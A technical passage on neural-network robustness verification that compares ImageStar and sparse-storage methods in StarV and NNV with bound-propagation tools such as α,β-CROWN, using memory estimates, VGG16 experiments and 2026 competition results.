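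Tran and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, calling the size of the input set the most important factor in a verifier's performance. They criticize earlier work for concentrating on the size of the network instead. They also suggest that all existing methods, including their own, scale to large networks only when the input set is small. Larger sets take more time and memory and make the approximation looser. Switching from exact to approximate analysis does not necessarily solve the memory problem, because every avoided split adds another full-sized generator image.

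## Memory and the sparse ImageStar

The first convolution of VGG16 or VGG19 turns a photograph into a 224 × 224 × 64 array, which holds 3,211,264 numbers. At eight bytes per number (double precision), the array takes 25.7 MB. A program that stores ImageStars in full needs one such array for the anchor and one for each generator. The approximate method adds a generator for every ReLU or max pooling window that it relaxes.

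In their 2020 paper, Tran and colleagues work out an example. If 100 pixels in VGG19's first ReLU layer can take either sign, the second convolution receives an ImageStar with 100 new generators, which need about 2.4 GB. (This counts 2³⁰ bytes to the gigabyte. In the decimal units used below, it is 2.6 GB.) Those 100 pixels are only three in every 100,000 of the layer. The memory grows in proportion to the number of generators:

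| Generators of size 224 × 224 × 64 | Double precision | Single precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.6 GB | 1.3 GB |
| 1,000 | 25.7 GB | 12.8 GB |
| 3,000 | 77.1 GB | 38.5 GB |
| 3,211,264 (every pixel uncertain) | 82.5 TB | 41.2 TB |

The computer in the 2020 experiments did not have enough memory to store 3,000 generators in double precision. Doubling the memory would still not have been enough, because the program must store both the input and the output of the second convolution, which are the same size.

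Exact analysis doesn't add generators, but it can store many ImageStars. Suppose a set with one generator has 34 uncertain pixels in this layer. Exact analysis produces up to 35 ImageStars with two arrays each, for a total of 70 arrays. The approximation produces one ImageStar with an anchor and 35 generators, for a total of 36 arrays, so it saves up to about half the memory. With more input generators, the number of ImageStars in exact analysis can grow much faster, and the approximation then saves more.

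### Why most of the stored numbers are zero

A generator that the approximate ReLU rule adds to this layer contains a single 1 and 3,211,263 zeros. A generator for one disturbed input pixel also starts with a single 1, and convolutions spread it slowly. With a 3 × 3 filter and stride 1, an input pixel affects only the 3 × 3 block of output positions around it. A second such layer widens the block to 5 × 5 and a third to 7 × 7. (The receptive field, which is the area of the input that affects one output, grows in the same way.) With 64 channels, the generator has at most 576, 1,600 and 3,136 non-zero numbers after one, two and three layers. If the layers keep the 224 × 224 size, 3,136 numbers are less than 0.1% of the array.

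VGG16 has five blocks of convolutions, each followed by max pooling. Pooling halves the height and width, so a generator covers a growing share of the image:

| End of block | Output size | Largest area one pixel reaches | Share of the array | Non-zero numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 × 224 × 64 | 5 × 5 | 0.05% | 1,600 |
| 2 | 112 × 112 × 128 | 7 × 7 | 0.4% | 6,272 |
| 3 | 56 × 56 × 256 | 10 × 10 | 3% | 25,600 |
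| 4 | 28 × 28 × 512 | 12 × 12 | 18% | 73,728 |
| 5 | 14 × 14 × 512 | 13 × 13 | 86% | 86,528 |

These are upper limits, because ReLU sets some generator entries back to zero. A pixel that is never positive becomes zero in every generator, and a relaxed pixel becomes zero in every generator except the one that the relaxation adds.

By the fifth block, few entries are still zero, but the arrays are 32 times smaller than in the first block. A generator for one pixel therefore never has more than 86,528 non-zero numbers in the convolutional layers, about 1/37 of the numbers that full storage needs for a generator in the first block.

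### Storing the generators as sparse columns

StarV, a Python verifier from the University of Florida and Toyota, uses a representation called SparseImageStar, which flattens each generator image into a column, places the columns side by side in a matrix, and stores only the non-zero entries. Each row of the matrix corresponds to one pixel position.

The 4 × 4 example shows the two storage formats that StarV offers. Suppose a second variable disturbs the pixel in row 3, column 3, and the convolution has stride 1. The output then has nine positions, numbered row by row. The first generator has a 1 at positions 1 and 2, and the second has −1 at position 6 and 1 at positions 8 and 9.

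```
coordinate format (COO)
  position        1   2   6   8   9
  generator       1   1   2   2   2
  value           1   1  -1   1   1

compressed sparse row format (CSR)
  running count   0   1   2   2   2   2   3   3   4   5
  generator       1   1   2   2   2
  value           1   1  -1   1   1
```

The coordinate format records the position of every entry. The compressed format sorts the entries by position and stores a running count of them instead. For instance, the count rises from 2 to 3 at position 6, so the third entry belongs there. With eight-byte values and four-byte indices, each non-zero number takes 16 bytes in the coordinate format and 12 in the compressed format. The compressed format also needs four bytes for every position in the layer. Sparse storage saves memory only when an array is large and mostly zeros. In this tiny case, full storage would take 18 numbers, fewer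 than the 20 in the compressed format.

Flattening a 4 × 4 image into a column puts positions 4 and 5 next to each other, although they are on opposite sides of the image, and separates positions 2 and 6, which are vertical neighbours. StarV's index shifting accounts for this without rebuilding the image.

With stride 1 and no padding, the filter weight in row p, column q maps an input pixel at row r, column s to the output at row r − p + 1, column s − q + 1. In the example, the first disturbed pixel is in row 1, column 2. The filter's top-left weight maps it to row 1, column 2 of the output, and the top-right weight maps it to row 1, column 1. The two lower weights would map it above the top edge, so the program drops them. This gives the two entries at positions 1 and 2 without processing any zeros.

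StarV then computes the convolution as a product of two sparse matrices, multiplying only non-zero numbers, and it handles average pooling the same way. This saves computation as well as memory. In VGG16's second convolution, ordinary convolution of one generator takes about 1.85 billion multiplications. A generator with 576 non-zero numbers needs about 332,000, because each of those numbers is multiplied by 3 × 3 weights in each of 64 filters.

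### VGG16 with up to 3,000 attacked pixels

In their StarV paper, Tran and colleagues test the format on the VGG16 network from the verification competition. They take one photograph of corn, choose pixels at random, and let each change by up to ε = 0.001/255. A "pixel" here is evidently a single colour value, since the competition counts 150,528 of them in a photograph. The time limit was 12 hours, on a computer with 125.7 GB of memory. StarV proved the network robust on all four input sets:

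| Attacked pixels | Final predicate variables | StarV, CSR (s) | StarV, COO (s) | nnenum (s) | β-CROWN (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 358 | 642 | 871 | 744 | 26,782 |
| 400 | 642 | 1,089 | 1,543 | 1,355 | over 12 hours |
| 1,000 | 1,613 | 2,512 | 4,077 | over 12 hours | over 12 hours |
| 3,000 | 4,871 | 7,709 | 17,362 | out of memory | over 12 hours |

Ordinary ImageStars ran out of memory in every case, in both StarV and NNV, and so did DeepPoly. α,β-CROWN exceeded the time limit in every case, as did Marabou, a verifier based on constraint solving.

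The comparison is not quite like for like, because nnenum and the two CROWN versions analysed a converted network with ReLU layers in place of max pooling, which can be harder to verify. The time-outs also don't reflect a lasting limit of the CROWN approach. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties on the VGG16 benchmark within a combined time limit of six hours. The perturbations in that benchmark range from one pixel to all 150,528.

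With 15 times as many attacked pixels, StarV took 12 times as long in the compressed format and 20 times as long in the coordinate format. Both formats describe the same sets, so they should lead to the same linear programs. The difference of more than two and a half hours between their running times at 3,000 pixels must therefore come mostly from handling the generators.

The analysis could handle so large a network because it needed relatively few variables. In the largest test, 3,000 variables represented the attacked pixels and the other 1,871 came from relaxed ReLUs and pooling windows. VGG16 has about 13.6 million ReLUs and 1.5 million pooling windows, so the analysis had to relax only about one in 8,000 of these.

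The reason ordinary ImageStars failed with 200 pixels is less clear. Even if all 358 variables had been present from the first layer, their generators and the anchor would have taken 9.2 GB in double precision, a small part of the machine's memory. Temporary copies may have used the rest. Many programs compute a convolution by first copying out every window, which repeats each number nine times for a 3 × 3 filter. StarV's sparse method avoids this step. A program that used less memory might therefore have completed the smallest test with full storage. At 3,000 pixels, the input and output of the second convolution alone would take 154 GB.

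### Where the memory goes

Tran and colleagues measured memory in a smaller test, with 20 attacked pixels on another photograph. Memory use peaked at 38.91 MB with sparse storage and 0.59 GB with full storage. They reported an 18-fold reduction, although these two figures give a factor of about 15.

The larger figure matches the memory needed for 23 arrays of the first block's size, enough for the anchor, the 20 original generators and two more. The smaller figure is consistent with storing the anchor in full (25.7 MB) and the running count in the compressed format (12.8 MB), for a total of 38.5 MB, plus less than 0.4 MB in total for 20 generators with 1,600 non-zero numbers each. If StarV uses this layout, the generators account for about 1% of the memory at that point, and the layer itself accounts for nearly all the rest.

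By the same estimate, the 3,000 original generators would take about 58 MB at the end of the first block, instead of the 77 GB needed to store them in full. Memory use peaks later, when the generators have spread. Even if all 4,871 variables of the largest test reached the fifth block with 86,528 non-zero numbers each, they would need about 5 GB.

### Speed on small images

Tran and colleagues also repeated the 2020 darkening attack on the three MNIST networks. StarV proved as many digits robust as NNV in every setting and one or two more in a few. These are the times for the large network with the threshold at 240, apparently averages per digit:

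| δ | StarV, full storage (s) | StarV, CSR (s) | StarV, COO (s) | NNV (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.288 | 0.691 | 1.008 | 0.942 |
| 0.010 | 0.496 | 0.893 | 1.353 | 2.333 |
| 0.015 | 0.784 | 1.182 | 1.842 | 5.445 |

StarV's largest speedups over NNV on the small, medium and large networks were 2.8, 8.5 and 4.6 times with the compressed format, and 3.1, 5.6 and 3.0 times with the coordinate format. With full storage, StarV was still up to 2.7, 6.9 and 6.9 times faster than NNV, so most of the gain can't come from leaving out zeros. Tran and colleagues credit index shifting, which they use for both kinds of storage. The programming language and the LP solver may matter too, since StarV and NNV are separate programs.

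On the large network, full storage was faster than either sparse format in every setting. An MNIST digit has only 784 pixels, so there is little memory to save, and managing the indices still takes time. On the medium network's largest input set, however, the compressed format took 0.639 seconds and full storage took 0.863.

### Where sparsity stops helping

The VGG16 test covers a far larger set than the 2020 experiments. Those used one generator, with an estimated width of 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ grey levels at a typical pixel, while StarV handled 3,000 independent generators, each with a range of 0.002 grey levels. The set is still small, because an ε of 0.001/255 is a thousandth of the smallest change an ordinary image file can record, and 3,000 values are only 2% of the photograph. All four large tests also use the same image, so they show StarV's capacity but give almost no evidence about how often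 VGG16 is robust.

A larger ε would leave more ReLUs uncertain, which would add more generators. With sparse storage, each additional generator takes little memory at first, but it still enlarges the later linear programs.

Perturbing every pixel independently leaves each generator as sparse as before but produces 150,528 of them. By the end of the fourth block, they could contain 11 billion non-zero numbers, which would take about 133 GB in the compressed format, roughly the whole memory of the test machine. This doesn't include any generators from relaxed layers.

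Some generators have few or no zeros to leave out. A uniform change in brightness affects every pixel, and a DeepFool perturbation usually affects most of them. Storing such a generator in the compressed format takes 12 bytes per number, compared with eight in full storage. The compressed format saves memory only while fewer than about two-thirds of the numbers are non-zero, so it can also take more memory than full storage in VGG16's fifth block. A program could switch to full storage at that point.

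Keeping fewer generators also saves memory but loses some precision. ModelStar does this for uncertain weights. StarV has a similar option in SparseStar, its representation for recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. SparseStar removes redundant generators and can also discard predicate variables based on the depth at which they arose. On two recurrent digit classifiers, the version that solved linear programs proved the most cases. The version that combined the strongest reduction with estimated ranges used less memory but proved the fewest.

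### Other tools

nnenum's developers changed their program in 2026 so that it uses less memory for convolutions and other sparse operations. They give no measurements in the competition report, and nnenum does not appear in the VGG16 results, which leave out tools that timed out on every instance.

Tumlin and colleagues list representations that NNV has added for video, uncertain weights and graphs, but not a sparse ImageStar. The graph representation, GraphStar, stores the connections between a graph's nodes alongside the nodes' uncertain values.

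Graphics processors could speed up the passes over the generators, but they usually have less memory than the host computer. Most teams in the 2026 competition chose a machine whose graphics card had 24 GB, enough for about 930 full generators from VGG16's first block in double precision. NNV's star-set methods still run only on the CPU. Vibecheck, a verifier that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in 2026 with an AI coding assistant, runs on a graphics processor and combines star sets with zonotopes and methods that keep only linear bounds for each neuron.

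## How ImageStar tools compare with other verifiers

NNV, n2v, nnenum and StarV all analyse convolutional networks with ImageStars or star sets, and Vibecheck uses star sets as one technique among several. n2v is a Python successor to NNV from the same group at Vanderbilt University. All five tools except StarV entered the 2026 verification competition. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won and Vibecheck came second, while NNV finished 5th, n2v 8th and nnenum 11th of 13 tools. As in 2025, the best tools combined bound propagation with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor (GPU).

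### Bounding a margin instead of computing a set

A bound-propagation verifier starts from the margin it has to prove positive and works backwards through the network. In an earlier example, the correct class scored ReLU(1 + α) + 0.25 and its rival scored ReLU(α), with −2 ≤ α ≤ 2. The margin is therefore

ReLU(1 + α) − ReLU(α) + 0.25.

The verifier replaces each uncertain ReLU with a straight line, chosen so that the result never exceeds the true margin. The first ReLU adds to the margin, so it needs a line below its graph, such as s(1 + α) for any slope s between 0 and 1. The second is subtracted, so it needs a line above, which is 1 + 0.5α. This gives

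margin ≥ (s − 0.5)α + s − 0.75.

A linear function on an interval is lowest at one of the ends, so no solver is needed. With s = 1 the bound is −0.75. α-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient ascent (its α refers to these slopes, not to a predicate variable). The best slope here is 0.5, which raises the bound to −0.25. The linear program on the relaxed ImageStar gave the same bound, which was not enough for a proof.

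Branch-and-bound now splits the problem at an uncertain neuron. If α ≤ 0, the second ReLU outputs zero, and choosing s = 0 gives a margin of at least 0.25. If α ≥ 0, the second ReLU outputs α, and choosing s = 1 gives a margin of at least 1.25. Both bounds are positive, so these two cases complete the proof. The exact ImageStar method needed three cases because it splits at every uncertain ReLU, whether or not the split matters for the property.

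The verifier must also use each branch's own constraint. Suppose the bound in the branch α ≤ 0 is 0.5 − α. Over the full range, its minimum is −1.5, at α = 2, which is outside the branch. The verifier can add βα for any β ≥ 0. This term is never positive inside the branch, so the sum is still a valid lower bound there, and β = 1 raises its minimum to 0.5. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) introduced this treatment of split constraints. It optimizes β by gradient ascent instead of solving linear programs, which took much longer in its experiments on CIFAR-10 networks.

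Bound propagation also scales differently with the number of disturbed pixels. A linear bound on one margin has one coefficient per neuron of the current layer, no matter how many inputs vary. For VGG16's first layer, that is 3.2 million coefficients, or 12.8 MB in single precision. A full ImageStar in which every input varies needs 150,529 arrays of that size. Bound propagation also needs further passes to bound the uncertain neurons in earlier layers, but a GPU can process many neurons and branches at once.

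α,β-CROWN looks for a counterexample before it does any of this. It uses projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that follows the network's gradient towards a wrong label. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) tested the tool on four benchmarks of image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. PGD settled all the violated instances, so only the others reached branch-and-bound.

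### VGG16 in the competition

Stanley Bak, who co-invented ImageStars and develops nnenum, proposed the VGG16 benchmark in 2022. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) lists it with 13.6 million neurons, about 36 times as many as the next largest scored network that year. The benchmark has one network with 138 million parameters and 18 instances, which change between one and all 150,528 input values. The 2026 results were:

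| Tool | Solved | Time on the first 15 instances (s) | Time on the last three (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 18 | 9 to 26 | 1,102, 1,051 and 1,103 |
| Vibecheck | 16 | 35 to 36 | 1,059 on one |
| PyRAT | 15 | 35 to 59 | none solved |
| NeuralSAT | 15 | 46 to 63 | none solved |
| NNV, n2v and nnenum | 0 | – | – |

All 18 properties were true. The six-hour budget allowed an average of 1,200 seconds per instance, so α,β-CROWN had little time to spare on the last three. NNV, n2v and nnenum entered the benchmark but are absent from its published results, so they must have timed out on every instance.

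Memory use can explain why ImageStar tools fail when every input varies, but not why they failed when a single pixel changed, since NNV passed one-generator sets through VGG16 in about a minute in 2020. Those sets were far narrower, which may explain the difference, but the failure may also have had technical causes. Ladner and colleagues do not report any.

Whether a verifier uses sets or linear bounds doesn't by itself determine how many instances it solves. PyRAT uses zonotopes, which also have generators, and solved 15 instances. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs CROWN and α-CROWN without branching, entered the benchmark but solved none. PyRAT can run on a GPU and doesn't need a linear program for every uncertain pixel, whereas NNV's star methods run on the CPU and rely on linear programs. These differences probably matter more than whether a tool uses generators.

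In StarV's 2025 VGG16 tests, by contrast, α,β-CROWN timed out every time on a converted network without max pooling. The conversion may have slowed α,β-CROWN down, since its current bound-propagation library handles max pooling directly. But the 2026 entry was also a newer version, with settings and hardware that its developers chose for the competition, and the input sets were different. We can't tell which difference mattered most without runs that change one at a time. The 2026 results also do not show how StarV would do on the competition's instances.

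### Results on other convolutional networks

VGG16 is an extreme case. On smaller convolutional networks, the gap ranges from nothing to almost everything. These are the numbers of instances solved in 2026, counting both proofs and counterexamples:

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | NNV | n2v | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins RUL (aircraft maintenance) | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
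| MetaRoom (camera movement) | 100 | 99 | 99 | 96 | 96 | 52 |
| Malware classification | 150 | 150 | 148 | 136 | 60 | 87 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 160 | 158 | 105 | 32 | – |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 177 | 178 | 90 | 35 | – |
| Challenging certified training | 60 | 38 | 33 | 3 | 4 | – |

The star tools do best where the input set is in some sense small, as in Collins RUL, whose robustness properties disturb between 2 and 16 inputs, and MetaRoom, where the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. In CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, by contrast, every colour value can change by 1/255. The α,β-CROWN team proposed those two benchmarks and removed the images that plain CROWN could already verify, so the counts cover only the harder cases.

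Part of the gap comes from how the tools search for counterexamples, not from their reachable sets. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, α,β-CROWN found 33 and 38 counterexamples. NNV, which only samples inputs, found 12 and 10, while n2v, which uses the stronger PGD attack, found 32 and 35. However, n2v proved no properties on either benchmark, while NNV reported 93 and 80 as true.

### Why the ranks do not measure ImageStars alone

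Each of the 24 benchmarks in the competition's regular track contributes up to 100 points, and a tool gets nothing for a benchmark it skips, so its total depends heavily on how many it enters. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344.0, NNV 1,149.5, n2v 984.5 and nnenum 489.3. nnenum entered 13 benchmarks and solved everything in two. It also incurred 58 penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, 54 of them on a benchmark of sentence classifiers. Without any penalties, it would have scored about 617 and still placed 11th.

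NNV solved 1,991 instances and received no penalties. In 963 of these, the property was violated, and NNV probably found most of the counterexamples by sampling, which it runs first. Many of the remaining 1,028 came from fully connected networks, which don't need ImageStars.

NNV also submits its probabilistic mode, which is based on conformal prediction. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) shows that its previous entry included this mode too. A "true" verdict from this mode earns the same 10 points as a proof, unless another tool submits a valid counterexample. Under this lenient rule, SobolBox earned full marks on one benchmark with 20 true properties, even though it only samples and optimizes and its developer describes its "true" verdicts as unsound. Ladner and colleagues do not list the benchmarks on which NNV used its probabilistic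 mode, so some of NNV's 1,028 verdicts may not be proofs.

### NNV's own tests

Tumlin and colleagues published a separate comparison in September 2026, between NNV's approximate methods and MathWorks' AI Verification Library. Two of the tests used convolutional benchmarks from earlier competitions:

| Benchmark | Tool | Proved | Violated | Unknown | Timed out | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
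| OVAL21 (30 instances) | NNV | 0 | 10 | 14 | 6 | 33.47 |
| OVAL21 | MathWorks | 0 | 9 | 21 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Collins RUL (62 instances) | NNV | 10 | 47 | 5 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Collins RUL | MathWorks | 10 | 47 | 5 | 0 | 0.65 |

OVAL21's creators chose its perturbations to defeat methods like NNV's, which helps explain the zero even though the benchmark's three CIFAR-10 networks are small, with at most 6,756 ReLUs. According to the 2022 competition report, they searched for the smallest perturbation at which a convex relaxation of each activation fails, and for the largest at which a standard attack still fails. They then set the bound two-thirds of the way from the smaller value to the larger. NNV's triangle relaxation is a convex relaxation of this kind, although its tighter pixel bounds could have allowed it to prove some cases. Proving these properties generally requires case splits.

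The violations are harder to explain, because a standard attack had usually failed at these perturbation sizes, yet both tools reported counterexamples for about a third of the instances. The Collins RUL counts are also inconsistent with the competition, where NNV and six other tools all found 45 true properties and 17 violated ones. Since the MathWorks library reproduced NNV's counts, the cause is more likely the properties, or how the test configured them, than the ImageStar analysis. Until someone explains the difference, the competition's Collins RUL figures are safer to use.

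On MNIST-ResNet-8, the MathWorks library matched NNV's proofs for all 25 images at every bound, so only the times differ:

| Largest change per pixel | NNV (s) | MathWorks (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 6.13 | 10.29 |
| 2/255 | 8.80 | 10.32 |
| 4/255 | 13.94 | 10.28 |
| 8/255 | 34.94 | 10.41 |

In this comparison, the MathWorks library uses DeepPoly, which does the same calculation regardless of the input set's width. NNV is therefore faster than the library for small perturbations but more than three times slower for the largest.

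### What a reachable set still offers

Tools in the competition check whether one property holds, and a single counterexample earns full points. Exact ImageStar analysis, when it finishes, can return every counterexample in the input set. This helps an engineer who wants to know whether a failure is an isolated point or covers a wide range of brightness.

A user can also inspect the range of every score in a reachable set before deciding which properties to check, then reuse the set to check them. Bound propagation can bound each score too, but it generally needs another backward pass, and perhaps a new search over branches, for each new combination of scores.

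Sets are especially convenient in closed-loop systems, where a network's output changes the state of a physical system and that state becomes part of the network's next input. Suppose the state x lies between 1 and 2, the controller outputs u = −0.5x, and the next state is x + u. If x and u share predicate variables, the next state is 0.5x, which lies between 0.5 and 1. Treating x and u as separate ranges would give 0 to 1.5. After ten steps, the interval is about 0.001 wide with shared variables and about 58 wide with separate ranges. Tran and colleagues built NNV for both closed-loop systems and classifiers. It uses the CORA toolbox to compute reachable sets for nonlinear physical models.

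However, some closed-loop questions don't need reachable sets. One 2026 benchmark combines a controller, a drone model and a Lyapunov function into a single verification problem. A Lyapunov function is an energy-like quantity whose steady decrease proves stability. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances, while NNV found nine counterexamples and proved none of the true properties. Reachable sets are most useful when the question is where the system can go over several steps and no one has found a function that proves it safe.

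### Conformal prediction for networks that are too large

NNV's probabilistic mode replaces propagation through the whole network with sampling. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying method, conformal inference. The user chooses a probability distribution over the input set. The program draws m inputs, runs the network on each and scores each output by how far it departs from a prediction. It sorts the scores and uses the ℓ-th smallest as a threshold. The estimated set contains all outputs with scores up to that threshold.

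The guarantee has two levels. Coverage is the probability that a new input from the same distribution has its output in the set. Confidence is the probability that the calibration sample was good enough to achieve that coverage. Tumlin and colleagues require 99.9% for both and use 9,230 calibration inputs per property. This is the smallest number for which the second-largest score can serve as the threshold. That threshold is too low only if at most one of the 9,230 scores falls in the top 0.1% of the distribution, and the probability of this is

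0.999⁹²³⁰ + 9230 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹²²⁹ ≈ 0.000999.

Using the largest score would require only 6,905 inputs, but one unusual output could then make the set much larger.

The simplest version encloses the outputs in a box, which is very loose when there are many outputs. A tighter version trains a small ReLU network to approximate the large one. NNV computes the small network's reachable set with its star methods, uses conformal inference to find a box that covers the difference between the two networks, and enlarges the set by that box. The result is an ordinary star, so NNV can check it with the usual linear programs.

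This brings back some of the original difficulties. Hashemi and colleagues found that when many pixels vary, the small network becomes hard to train and NNV can run out of memory while analysing it. Their alternative, which needs no training, takes the convex hull of a sample of outputs and adds a "clipping block" to the end of the original network to keep outputs within the hull. Conformal inference then only has to account for the difference between the clipped and unclipped outputs. They applied this method to segmentation networks for street scenes and medical images, with perturbations across the whole image.

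Tumlin and colleagues tested NNV's version on TinyYOLO, a small object detector from the competition. They chose three of its 72 properties at random, and NNV returned true for all three, taking 111 to 132 seconds each. They present the mode as meant for networks where sound analysis is intractable. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 properties in the 2026 competition, so that description applies more to NNV's sound methods than to the field as a whole.

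The guarantee is weak against attackers because they do not draw images at random. In the 4 × 4 example, if α is uniform between −2 and 2, a set with 99.9% coverage may miss the outputs for an interval of α of length 0.004, and an attacker can choose α from that interval. The problem grows with the number of pixels. Suppose a network fails only when each of 20 independent pixels is in the upper half of its range. This happens for about one random image in a million, so 9,230 samples have less than a 1% chance of including one. An attacker can produce such an image every time by brightening all 20 pixels.
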